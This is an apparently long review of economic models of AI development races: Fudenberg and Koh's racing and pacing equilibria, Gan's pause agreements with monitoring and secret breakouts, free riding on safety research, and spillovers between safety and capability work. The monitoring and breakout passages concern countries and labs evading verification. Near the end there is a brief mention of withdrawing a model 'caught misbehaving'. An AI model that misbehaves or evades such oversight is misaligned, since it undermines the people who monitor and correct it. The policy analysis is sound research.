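| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Pacing only |

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the safe level worth as much as it is under the actual, rising hazard.

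Suppose that λ is 0.3, α is 2, β is 1 and r is 3. The value of racing is then 0.435 at any g, and the results for different safety speeds are:

| Safety speed (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.444 | Both |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.455 | Both |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.476 | Pacing only |

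The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, these numbers correspond to a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a hazard of 3 percent a year.

At a g of 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so neither would prefer that they both slow down. A disaster is certain eventually, and on average it comes after 3.3 units of time. But profits after that date would be only about 0.1 percent of the value of a race without disasters, so the firms hardly care. They also ignore the harm a disaster would do to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of that harm.

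Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a rising hazard whose effective value is 0.9 and g at 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. One firm is at the safe level and its rival is slightly behind. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. If the leader slows down, its rival catches up. Slowing down is then worth 0.370 by their formula if both firms pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

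Firms can also base their choices on past behavior. For example, both might pace until either departs from pacing, then race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing to each firm. This holds for more general profits than those above.

But cooperation isn't always safe. If both racing and pacing are equilibria and r + λ is below α, the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. Each firm earns large profits during its turns, but the arrangement exposes both to disaster.

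### Why faster safety progress favours pacing

When safety progresses faster, a pacing firm can go faster too, so it gives up less growth. In the example, pacing becomes possible when g reaches 0.7, and racing stops being an equilibrium when g passes 0.85. If the hazard rises with distance above the safe level, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms get ahead of that level more slowly. This favours racing, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the effect of giving up less growth is at least as strong, as long as each further step above the safe level adds no more hazard than the last.

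A higher hazard favours pacing because only racing exposes the firms to it. A lower discount rate favours pacing only when the hazard rises with distance, because the worst hazards of a race then come late and patient firms give them more weight. If the hazard is constant, neither cutoff depends on the discount rate.

How the danger begins determines whether very fast safety progress can end racing. If the hazard jumps to 0.3 at the safe level, both cutoffs fall toward zero as g approaches 1, so racing must eventually stop being an equilibrium. If the hazard instead rises smoothly from zero, at κ per unit of distance, racing can survive however close g gets to 1. Racing firms then gain only a little growth over pacing firms, but they also move into danger very slowly, and the benefit and the danger shrink together. In the limit, racing remains an equilibrium if κ is at most

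α × (r − α + β)

which is 4 with the example's values. Pacing is also an equilibrium if κ is at least 2. At a κ of 3 and a g of 0.99, for example, the effective hazard is about 0.015, and the cutoffs are 0.01 and 0.02. If the firms were more patient, with an r of 2, the two limits on κ would be 1 and 2, and a κ of 3 would rule out racing.

Safety research can therefore have opposite effects on the race, depending on what it improves. Suppose g is 0.8 and the hazard above the safe level is 0.3, so pacing is possible. Research that raises g to 0.9 makes pacing the only equilibrium. Research that leaves g unchanged but halves the hazard above the safe level to 0.15 makes racing the only equilibrium. A future without risk was possible before, but the firms would now face a 14 percent chance of disaster in the first unit of time, and disaster would eventually be certain. This is a more extreme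 form of the offsetting that occurs when labs use better safety research to go faster, because here the firms give up a completely safe option.

### Firms that are already too far ahead

The firms have to start pacing before they get too far above the safe level. A pause works only if it lasts until safety catches up, and until then the firms lose growth and remain in danger. The further above that level they are, the longer the pause has to last and the later they benefit from it.

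With the example's values and a g of 0.9, two equal firms prefer to pause if they are less than 0.075 above the safe level and to race if they are further above it. Returning to the safe level from that distance takes a pause of 0.083 units of time. If a unit is ten years, firms that had raced for seven and a half years would refuse a ten-month pause that would make them completely safe. Pacing from the safe level is worth about 10 percent more than racing, but a pause of that length would leave their profits about 8 percent lower than if they had raced, and they would also earn less during the pause. At a g of 0.8, they would refuse a pause longer than about five months.

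In the models with a takeoff period, a late pause fails because little danger remains. It also fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger never ends, because firms that discount the future heavily don't want to wait for the reward. A regulator that wanted to start pacing after a long race might have to compensate the firms or force them to pause, even if they would have paced voluntarily had they started earlier.

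### Hidden progress

These results assume that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. AI companies have internal models that outsiders don't see until later, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A firm's progress earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to its rival only after L units of time.

If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival can't respond for that long. By then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g) × L. If its rival now races too, it can't close the gap, and the cheater enjoys higher profits until disaster strikes. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, and at intermediate hazards there is a longest lag, L*, at which the firms can still sustain pacing. In the example, L* is:

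| Safety speed (g) | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No lag works |
| 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | Any lag works |

At a g of 0.8, the longest lag is about three years if a unit of time is ten years, and about seven months if everything happens five times as fast, so that a unit is two years. Fast safety progress makes secrecy less of a problem, because a cheater gains a smaller lead in the same time and faces the same hazard.

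Racing is also harder to rule out when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh find that joint racing remains possible at every lag, even at high hazards. This result uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which only requires that neither firm wants to change its whole plan at the start. If a firm's rival races no matter what, slowing down gives up profit without making anyone safer, since the rival alone determines the danger.

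Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators of AI models, such as METR, follow their internal research. The case for openness is less clear in other models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that when states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically reduce safety if they are close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the two firms start out level and know it, and openness helps because each can react quickly if the other cheats.

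The lag version assumes that an internal model can't cause a disaster before deployment, so it leaves out a danger that openness might also reveal. METR's May 2026 report, which Fudenberg and Koh cite, is about the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If such internal models are dangerous, hidden progress would be riskier than the lag version implies, but also less attractive to a firm that expects to suffer from a disaster.

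### Nobody pays for the safety progress

The main limit of Fudenberg and Koh's model is that it takes safety progress as given, with no firm paying for it. The model therefore shows when firms would respond to safety progress by holding back, but not whether there would be enough of that progress.

If the firms had to produce safety knowledge themselves, each would have a reason to leave the work to the other, since both benefit from a higher safe level. Pacing could help, because firms that go more slowly need less compute for capability research and could use the compute they save for safety. It could also make the problem worse if slower growth left them with less money. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

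Holding g constant also rules out changes in the pressure to race over time. Because g is measured relative to the fastest possible speed of development, it would fall if safety findings became harder to make, or if AI systems sped up capability research more than safety research. In the example, two firms pacing at a g of 0.8 could no longer sustain it once g fell permanently below 0.7, even though the stock of safety knowledge would still be growing.

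In the model, the firms also know exactly where the safe level is. In practice, people learn it from tests and accidents, and may disagree about it. To be sure of staying safe, firms would have to stay below their best estimate, and so would grow more slowly. A firm could also exceed the safe level while claiming to pace. A small mistake might matter little if the hazard rises smoothly, but it could be disastrous if the hazard jumps.

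### Agreements between countries

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI systems but continue their safety research. If both keep to it, a 12-month pause lowers the overall probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. (These figures assume that the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff.) But a secret breakout becomes faster the longer the pause lasts, because the countries' computing power keeps growing while their official AI programmes stand still.

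Gan starts with a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which he calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and has to rely on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

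The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows. It catches up in 8.6 months if it secretly restarts one year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it restarts after two years. The gap between the two countries' AI systems is the same on all these dates, so a government that watches only the gap would not notice that the follower could catch up faster.

An agreement also has to be worth its cost. Gan gives each country four possible payoffs:

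| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| A country breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors find a breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. A country therefore keeps to the pause if inspectors would catch it in time with a probability of at least 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Reaching this probability takes more monitoring when the time to respond is shorter. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, the difference between pausing and racing. At Gan's assumed cost, this means that the agreement needs a response time of at least 6.9 months:

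| Month of the pause | Time to respond to a breakout by the follower | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it lasts 31.8 months, and if monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, which on Gan's numbers would require cheaper monitoring or different terms. Even when the agreement could work, both countries racing remains an equilibrium, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

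Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't face this problem because their top speed is always 1. A firm that has paced for years can cheat no faster than it could at the start, so L* never changes. Gan's countries build up unused compute during the pause, which lets them cheat faster. Limiting the growth of compute would make the agreement last longer. If compute doubled every 3 months instead of every 6, the agreement would last only 10.9 months.

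Safety research can extend the agreement if it makes pausing more valuable than cheating. Gan considers a verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. He estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. If the corresponding risk in the game falls from 10 to 6.8 percent, the payoff from pausing rises to 2.6 and the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study another possibility, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

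Safety research also affects whether the threat to restart is believable. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered cheating would then prefer to keep waiting, since restarting would probably be fatal, and the follower could cheat without fear of a restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the threat works from the start, but the countries gain less from pausing, and the agreement holds for only 0.1 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 5.3 months.

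The more similar the rivals are, the less time they have to respond to cheating. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too fast for an agreement to work at the assumed monitoring cost, but not at half that cost. If the two countries are equally advanced, a country that cheats is ahead at once. An agreement can then work only if a small lead is harmless. At the assumed cost, a lead would have to take at least 6.9 months of full-speed progress to become decisive.

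Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are much less reliable than the finding that response times shrink. The game also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in his scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still finish the takeoff first, in month 39.6. Response time therefore matters most if a country can use a temporary lead for something its rival can't reverse, such as a military advantage.

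## What happens when safety findings spill over?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances without any investment, but real labs have to invest in safety research. Their findings can spread to rivals or help build more capable models. Spillovers between labs mostly weaken the incentive to do safety research, whereas spillovers between safety and capability research can strengthen or weaken it.

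### Contributing to a shared stock

If every lab can use every safety finding, safety knowledge is a public good, and each lab would like the others to pay for it. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, study this problem for a good that accumulates. In the letters used for safety knowledge, the stock follows

growth of S = (sum of everyone's contributions) − δ × S

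where δ is the rate of decay. Everyone benefits from the current stock, and the cost of contributing rises with the square of the amount. Fershtman and Nitzan compare contributors who commit at the start to a schedule of contributions with contributors who can look at the stock at any time and adjust. Marsiliani and Renström, in *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy*, summarise the ranking: contributors who commit end up giving less than would be best for the group, and contributors who adjust give even less.

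A small example shows the sizes involved. Three labs share one stock. Another unit of knowledge is worth 1 − S ÷ 100 a year to each lab, so it is worth nothing once the stock reaches 100. Contributing u units a year costs u² ÷ 2, and the discount rate is 5 percent. Solving the model gives:

| How the labs decide | Long-run stock if knowledge decays by 15 percent a year | Years to build half the long-run stock if knowledge never decays |
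|---|---|---|
| Together, for their joint benefit | 75 | 2.5 |
| Separately, with fixed schedules | 50 | 4.6 |
| Separately, reacting to the stock | 45 | 5.8 |

The middle row shows ordinary free riding, in which each lab counts only its own third of the benefit. In the last row, a lab also knows that the others will do less if it does more. With decay, each lab in the example cuts its yearly contribution by 0.022 for every unit in the stock. When one lab adds a unit, the other two together contribute 0.044 less a year, so for the first lab the unit in effect decays at 19.4 percent a year instead of 15. Fershtman and Nitzan explain that a contributor can free ride on others' future contributions as well as their present ones.

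In the last column, knowledge doesn't decay, and the stock reaches 100 in all three cases. Free riding then only delays reaching that level. The delay would be a minor problem for a danger spread over centuries, but a serious one for an 18-month takeoff.

### Can contributors do better?

Fershtman and Nitzan's contributors lower their contributions in a straight line as the stock rises. Later papers allow other strategies. Dockner and Nishimura report in *Private Investment of a Public Project* that Wirl (1996) found curved strategies that leave every contributor better off. They go further and construct an equilibrium that sustains the efficient stock.

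In some models of shared stocks, contributors give more when the stock is higher. Suppose three labs benefit equally from a stock of safety knowledge. A unit costs 1 and decays by 15 percent a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the unit must bring benefits of 0.20 a year to be worth its cost. At the efficient stock, one more unit brings the three labs exactly 0.20 a year in total, but each lab gets only 0.067. A lab is willing to pay for that unit if the other two respond by together contributing an extra 0.133 a year.

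This equilibrium is fragile. Each lab is indifferent about how much it contributes, so it gains nothing by following the rule. The efficient stock is also unstable. If the stock starts slightly below the efficient level and the labs follow the rule, the shortfall grows by about 5 percent a period.

Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, map out all the equilibria in which everyone behaves alike, using climate change as their example. The equilibrium most earlier papers had studied, in which behaviour changes smoothly with the stock, is the worst for everyone. In the equilibria with the best long-run outcomes, countries settle at a target level of atmospheric carbon, and something like a threat keeps them there. If one country pollutes too much, the others don't offset the excess, and the climate may drift to a worse level and stay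 there.

Labs could try to deter free riding on safety research by threatening not to make up for a rival that stops doing its share. The threat may be hard to believe, because carrying it out would put every lab in more danger. Labs would also have to tell shirking from bad luck, since either can slow research. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) models agents who add to a common stock and finds that such threats cannot overcome free riding as long as all the agents behave alike after every history of play.

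Contributors to a shared project do better when it has a completion point. In Marx and Matthews's *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), contributors see only the total contributed so far, yet they can essentially complete the project if they are patient, have similar preferences and have plenty of time. It helps if the benefit jumps at completion. Safety knowledge could have such a point if the danger fell sharply at some known level of knowledge. There is no such point if each finding removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, as in Gan's hazard equation.

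Results like these make it hard to predict how much knowledge labs would build. *The Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2012) finds a range of possible long-run stocks when people can withdraw their contributions. It treats goods that shrink only through decay as a separate case, and published knowledge belongs there because a lab can't take a finding back.

A government could pay part of the cost instead of relying on labs' strategies. *Dynamic Voluntary Provision of Public Goods and Optimal Steady-State Subsidies* (Yanase 2006) finds that the subsidy that produces the efficient stock follows a simple rule if contributors commit to schedules, but depends in a complicated way on the details of the economy if they react to the stock. In the example with three labs and 15 percent decay, the government should pay two thirds of each lab's costs if the labs commit and about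 81 percent if they react. To calculate the second figure, it would need the decay rate, the discount rate and the value of knowledge, and nobody knows these for AI safety.

An insurer could also pay for safety research. Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends a single specialised insurer for catastrophic AI accidents, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He lists safety research among the ways insurers reduce their losses. An insurer that covered all the leading labs would gain from a finding whichever of them used it, so spillovers between those labs would no longer discourage the research. It would still give too little weight to disasters with losses larger than it could pay.

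### Research joint ventures

Rival firms can also do their research together. The standard model of this comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms sell the same product, and each can do research that lowers its own production cost by x and its rival's by β × x, where β is the spillover. They then compete for customers.

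Whether cooperation produces more research depends on the spillover rate β. A firm's research lowers its own cost, which lets it take customers from its rival, but the spillover lowers the rival's cost too. These two effects on the rival cancel when β is one half. Below one half, research by one firm harms the other, so firms that decide together do less of it. Above one half, it helps the other firm, so they do more. If the price falls by 1 for each unit sold and a firm pays x² to lower its unit cost by x, cooperation lowers research by 35 percent when β is 0.25 and raises it by 61 percent when β is 0.75.

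Safety research differs from other research because a catastrophe would hurt every lab. If one lab becomes safer, its rivals benefit even when they learn nothing from it. This suggests that labs would usually do more safety research jointly than separately, even when spillovers are small, unless they use safer methods mainly to go faster and win customers from each other.

The same reasoning suggests that a lab with a safety finding should want to publish it. In Gan's race between three labs, each lab accounts for a third of a cumulative hazard of 1.39. A finding that cuts a lab's hazard by 10 percent lowers the total by 0.046 if only the lab that made it uses it, and by 0.139 if all three do. The rivals might speed up in response, but in that model this offsets only about a quarter to a third of such gains. Free riding makes labs do too little safety research, but it gives them no reason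 to hide what they find. A lab would need some other reason for secrecy, such as that the finding would also help rivals build better products.

### A provider and its customers

Spillovers also occur between an AI company and the businesses that use its models. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The firms bear the cost when a chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving unqualified legal advice. The provider and the firms can both pay for safety training, but the provider's training improves the model for every firm, while a firm's own training helps only that firm.

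Tsoy measures the two kinds of training with a single formula:

effective training data = (firm's own data) + (provider's data + 1)^ρ

The exponent ρ reflects that a firm's own data fit its task better than the provider's data do. If ρ were one half, 10,000 examples collected by the provider would help a travel agency about as much as 100 of its own, but they would help all the agencies at once.

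The provider chooses how much to invest before it bargains with the firms over the price of access. Suppose that safety training costs the provider 300 and saves five firms 100 each, and that bargaining gives the provider half of what the firms save. It would earn only 250, so it doesn't do the training, even though the total savings exceed the cost. In Tsoy's full model, too, the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because it isn't fully paid for what its customers gain. The firms, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot not only lowers a firm's costs but also wins customers from its competitors.

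In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment. Strict ones also cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors, whose costs fall on identifiable firms. The provider's incentive would probably be weaker for a catastrophe, since many victims would not be its customers. The model also has only one round of investment, so safety knowledge doesn't build up.

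### When labs share capability findings

Free riding could be useful if labs shared the research that makes AI more powerful. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Each lab's research then advances a frontier that all the labs share.

This removes both reasons for racing in his model. A lab can't get ahead, so its chance of winning the prize stays at one third however much research it does. Suppose one of three labs does enough extra research to bring the shared frontier forward by a third of a month. The lab gains a third of a month's discounting, but the shared hazard rises by a third of V, the hazard that a month's delay would remove. The lab therefore compares V with the discount rate, which is the same comparison that sets the pace under a common rule. The equilibrium is that slower pace, which lowers the probability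 of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent.

Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start in the meantime. In his model, a lab three months ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 38 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.
- **Private research.** Work that a lab keeps out of the shared frontier gives it a reason to speed up again.
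- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings also reach labs in other countries, which the model leaves out.

Private research seems the most damaging of the three, because a lab does best when the others publish and it doesn't. Gan says that openness is not self-enforcing, so the labs would still need an agreement and a way to check it. His result also determines only the total amount of research, not who does it. In his model, a lab's only loss from putting compute into research comes through the shared path, so there is no ordinary free riding. If research were also expensive, labs would probably go even more slowly than under the common rule.

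He treats publishing safety findings as a separate policy that makes each lab less dangerous but does not remove the prize for arriving first.

### Capability research that teaches safety

People often learn how to make a technology safe by developing it. In the growth models, where A is the stock of productive ideas and B is safety knowledge, a simple way to represent this is to add a term to the growth of B:

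growth of B = (safety researchers)^λ × B^φ + m × (capability researchers)^λ × A^φ

Here m is a fraction between 0 and 1 that measures how much capability research contributes to safety. Even a small m can matter, because far more people work on capability. Suppose 95 researchers work on capability and 5 on safety, with λ = 1, φ = 0 and m = 0.1. The capability researchers then add 9.5 units a year to safety knowledge, while the safety researchers add 5.

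Moving one person from capability to safety still helps, but the gain is 0.9 units instead of 1. A complete halt in capability research would be more costly, because it would cut the growth of safety knowledge by about two thirds. (The hazard might still fall, since capability would stop growing too.)

A pause has a different effect if people learn about safety from technology that already exists. The extra term then depends on the level of A, so the learning continues while development stops. Gan's rule works this way for the half of a lab's usual learning that needs no dedicated compute.

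If that half came from building new models instead, a pause would stop it. A one-year pause at the start of Gan's takeoff would then add about 0.52 to the stock instead of 1.03. By a rough calculation, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 57 percent, rather than to 40 percent as in Gan's fitted model.

Under a stricter assumption, nobody can develop a safety method before the technology it protects against exists, so B can never exceed A. Safety research done during a pause would then stop being useful once B caught up with A. A plan to do all the learning first and the development later would fail, and pausing several times during development would be better.

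### Safety research that speeds up capability

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers can make it less likely to say harmful things, and it also makes the chatbot more useful. Whether such work lowers total risk depends on how much it speeds up development.

In Gan's takeoff scenario, ending the takeoff a month earlier adds roughly 0.085 to the cumulative hazard of 1.39. By a rough calculation, a new method that cuts the hazard by 10 percent at every level of capability but also speeds up capability research lowers total risk unless it ends the takeoff more than about 1.8 months earlier. That would require capability research to become about 18 percent faster, so a method that made models 10 percent safer and research 5 percent faster would still lower total risk.

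In a race, a lab has a private reason to do safety research if the research also improves its products, because the lab then benefits even if no other lab becomes safer. This partly solves the free-rider problem. But it draws labs toward the safety research that helps their products most, which may not be the research that reduces the danger most, and it gives them a reason to keep the results secret.

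Gan finds that this spillover makes the burden of a safety rule uncertain for a regulator. He imagines a regulator who must fix the shares of compute for safety, capability and customers before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possibilities, which differ in, for example, how productive safety research is and whether old findings still protect stronger models. In three of them, safety research also advances capability. The rule must keep both lost customer services and delay within set limits in every case. The regulator picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the truth.

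If safety research doesn't speed up capability, one fixed rule works almost as well as a rule chosen with perfect knowledge, with a regret of at most 0.28 percentage points. In that case, the regulator may be wrong about how much a rule improves safety, but knows exactly how much it reduces service and delays AI. If safety research does speed up capability, the same rule delays AI and reduces service to customers less than expected, so a better-informed regulator would have required more safety research.

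The worst-case regret is then 5.9 points, in the case where customers can use all the compute that labs free up after the takeoff and the limit on lost services is 11.5 percent. Finding out in advance whether safety research speeds up capability would remove that regret entirely. Finding out whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it at all. (Both results come from a search over constant rules, so a more flexible rule might do better.)

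This spillover also makes any safety quota hard to enforce. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured on aligning superintelligent AI, and Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. A lab could meet a quota by relabelling work it would have done anyway.

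### Can a temporary subsidy be enough?

If safety research is profitable in itself, it might need only a temporary push. Economists have studied a similar question about clean energy, using a theory of how inventors choose between fields. According to *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002), inventors prefer fields whose products are scarce and therefore expensive, but they also prefer fields with large markets. The balance between these opposing forces depends on how easily buyers can replace one kind of product with the other.

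Neither Acemoglu's paper nor the later work on clean energy discusses AI safety, so applying the theory to it is an inference. Let B be the stock of safety knowledge and A the stock of capability knowledge, and suppose that the two kinds of research pay equally well when the stocks are equal. Acemoglu's equations then give

(reward for safety research) ÷ (reward for capability research) = (B ÷ A)^(ω − 1/E)

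E is the elasticity of substitution between safety and capability. Buyers treat the two as substitutes when E is above 1 and as complements when it is below 1. The parameter ω measures how far each kind of research builds on its own past findings. Each uses only its own stock of findings when ω is 1, and draws equally on both stocks when ω is 0, where spillovers are largest.

If safety knowledge is half as advanced as capability knowledge, the formula gives:

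| Case | E | ω | Reward for safety research, relative to capability research | Where researchers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, no spillovers | 3 | 1 | 0.63 | Capability, so safety falls further behind |
| Substitutes, large spillovers | 3 | 0.2 | 1.10 | Safety, so the gap narrows |
| Complements, no spillovers | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Safety, so the gap narrows |

A temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect only in the first case. A subsidy of more than 59 percent would make safety research pay better than capability research. If researchers then moved to safety, and safety knowledge grew by 10 percent a year while capability knowledge stood still, the two stocks would be equal after just over seven years. After that, safety research would pay better without any subsidy. If the government ended the subsidy after five years, safety research would still pay 13 percent less, and researchers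 would return to capability research.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, reach this kind of result for clean and dirty energy. If the two are close enough substitutes, temporary policies can permanently redirect research toward clean technology, but waiting makes the task longer and more expensive because dirty technology keeps improving. If they are weaker substitutes, the policies have to be permanent. If they are complements, the economy can't grow without using more dirty energy, so growth has to stop to prevent disaster.

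For AI, it is better for safety and capability to be complements than substitutes. Clean energy prevents harm by replacing dirty energy, but safety knowledge makes capable systems less harmful while people go on using them. If a bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts until the agent is reliable, every gain in capability makes reliability more valuable, and labs have a commercial reason to improve both together. A temporary subsidy would then have little lasting effect, since labs would return to their old balance of safety and capability work once it ended. A government that wanted more safety than customers pay for would have to keep subsidizing it.

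Which case applies probably depends on the kind of danger. Customers notice unreliable products, so ordinary reliability looks like a complement to capability. A small chance of a worldwide catastrophe hardly affects whether a customer buys a product, so the market gives labs little reason to reduce it at any value of E. The formula assumes that buyers pay for both kinds of knowledge, but they mostly don't pay for knowledge that reduces catastrophic risk. A subsidy for research on catastrophic risk would have to be permanent, unless the same methods also made products reliable.

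### Labs with stocks of their own

None of these models has rival labs that each choose, over time, how fast to build their own stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's model, the share that racing labs devote to safety is fixed. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose their safety spending only once. Doraszelski's firms do build separate stocks of knowledge, but that knowledge helps them win a patent and isn't about safety.

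A model that combined these features might give each lab a stock that grows according to

growth of own S = own research + β × (rivals' research) − δ × own S

where β is again the spillover between labs. With β at 1, the labs would in effect share one stock, as in Fershtman and Nitzan's model. With β at 0, each lab would have to learn everything for itself, but a catastrophe at a careless rival would still harm the careful ones.

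Such a model could show whether a lab that leads in safety slows down or uses its advantage to go faster, and whether a lab that is behind catches up or waits for the leader's findings. If a large stock of knowledge led labs to do less research, as it often does in Doraszelski's race, the leader might cut back on safety research just as its rivals came to rely on its findings.

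## How well are the models' key quantities measured?

A model in which each lab builds its own stock of safety knowledge would need numbers for how fast the stock grows, how fast it fades and how rivals react to each other. Existing models need most of these numbers too, and the majority are guesses.

The 2026 papers on AI races are also working papers that other researchers have had little time to check. Gan reports that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and that he checked all the output himself. Others can check the algebra fairly easily, because he prints the equations and has put interactive versions of the models online, but it is much harder to check whether the inputs resemble the real world.

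### Working backwards to the safety yield

Nobody has measured the safety yield. Gan fits it so that a 12-month pause at the start, with compute standing still, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, the fall expected from a regime in which outsiders assess companies' risk. With σ as the yield and the two probabilities written as cumulative hazards, the equation is

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ)) ÷ σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

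The first term is the danger from the existing model during the pause, which starts at 0.00235 a month and shrinks as the lab learns. The second is the full-speed hazard after an extra year of learning. Solving for the yield gives 0.086. The first term is only 0.018, and ignoring it would give 0.083. The yield therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio of two judgments and the length of the pause, which Gan chose.

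The judgments come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that the AI Futures Project published after spending most of a week on the proposals. The group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It offers the figures "for the sake of example", as conclusions that imaginary assessors might reach.

The yield depends heavily on the 40 percent figure. The table shows the results of refitting Gan's equations with the full-speed risk kept at 75 percent. The last column gives the shortest time a lab would need to bring its final model within the regulator's limit on monthly hazard if it put all its compute into safety research.

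| Risk under the assessment regime | Safety yield per month | Months to halve the hazard at the usual safety share | Shortest time to meet the hazard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.117 | 5.9 | 14 months |
| 40 percent (Gan's case) | 0.086 | 8.0 | 17 months |
| 50 percent | 0.060 | 11.5 | 22 months |
| 60 percent | 0.037 | 18.9 | 32 months |

The regulator allows 30 months, so in the last row no policy could meet both of its commitments. The length of the pause matters just as much. If the regime gave the lab only 6 extra months, the yield would have to be about 0.17 to reduce risk by the same amount, whereas with 24 extra months a yield of 0.045 would be enough.

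Under the assessment regime in the blog post, companies could keep developing as long as assessors judged the monthly risk low enough, so it isn't a pause either. The AI Futures Project expects part of the benefit to come from measures other than extra research time, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, using safer but more expensive designs, and monitoring models more closely. Gan attributes the whole reduction to safety knowledge. If those other measures cut the hazard by a factor of 1.65 and knowledge cut it by the same factor again, the yield would be 0.044, about half of Gan's figure.

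There are also reasons to expect a higher yield, at least later on. The AI Futures Project thinks time is worth more late in the takeoff, partly because more capable AI systems could help with alignment research. Gan cites Amodei's claim that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but adds that this is not a number a regulator can rely on.

### Inputs that break the race

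The racing results depend on other inputs besides the yield. Gan sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose to put half of their compute into capability research. No strength of competition has this effect if the full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, if risk under the assessment regime is above about 49 percent, or if state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

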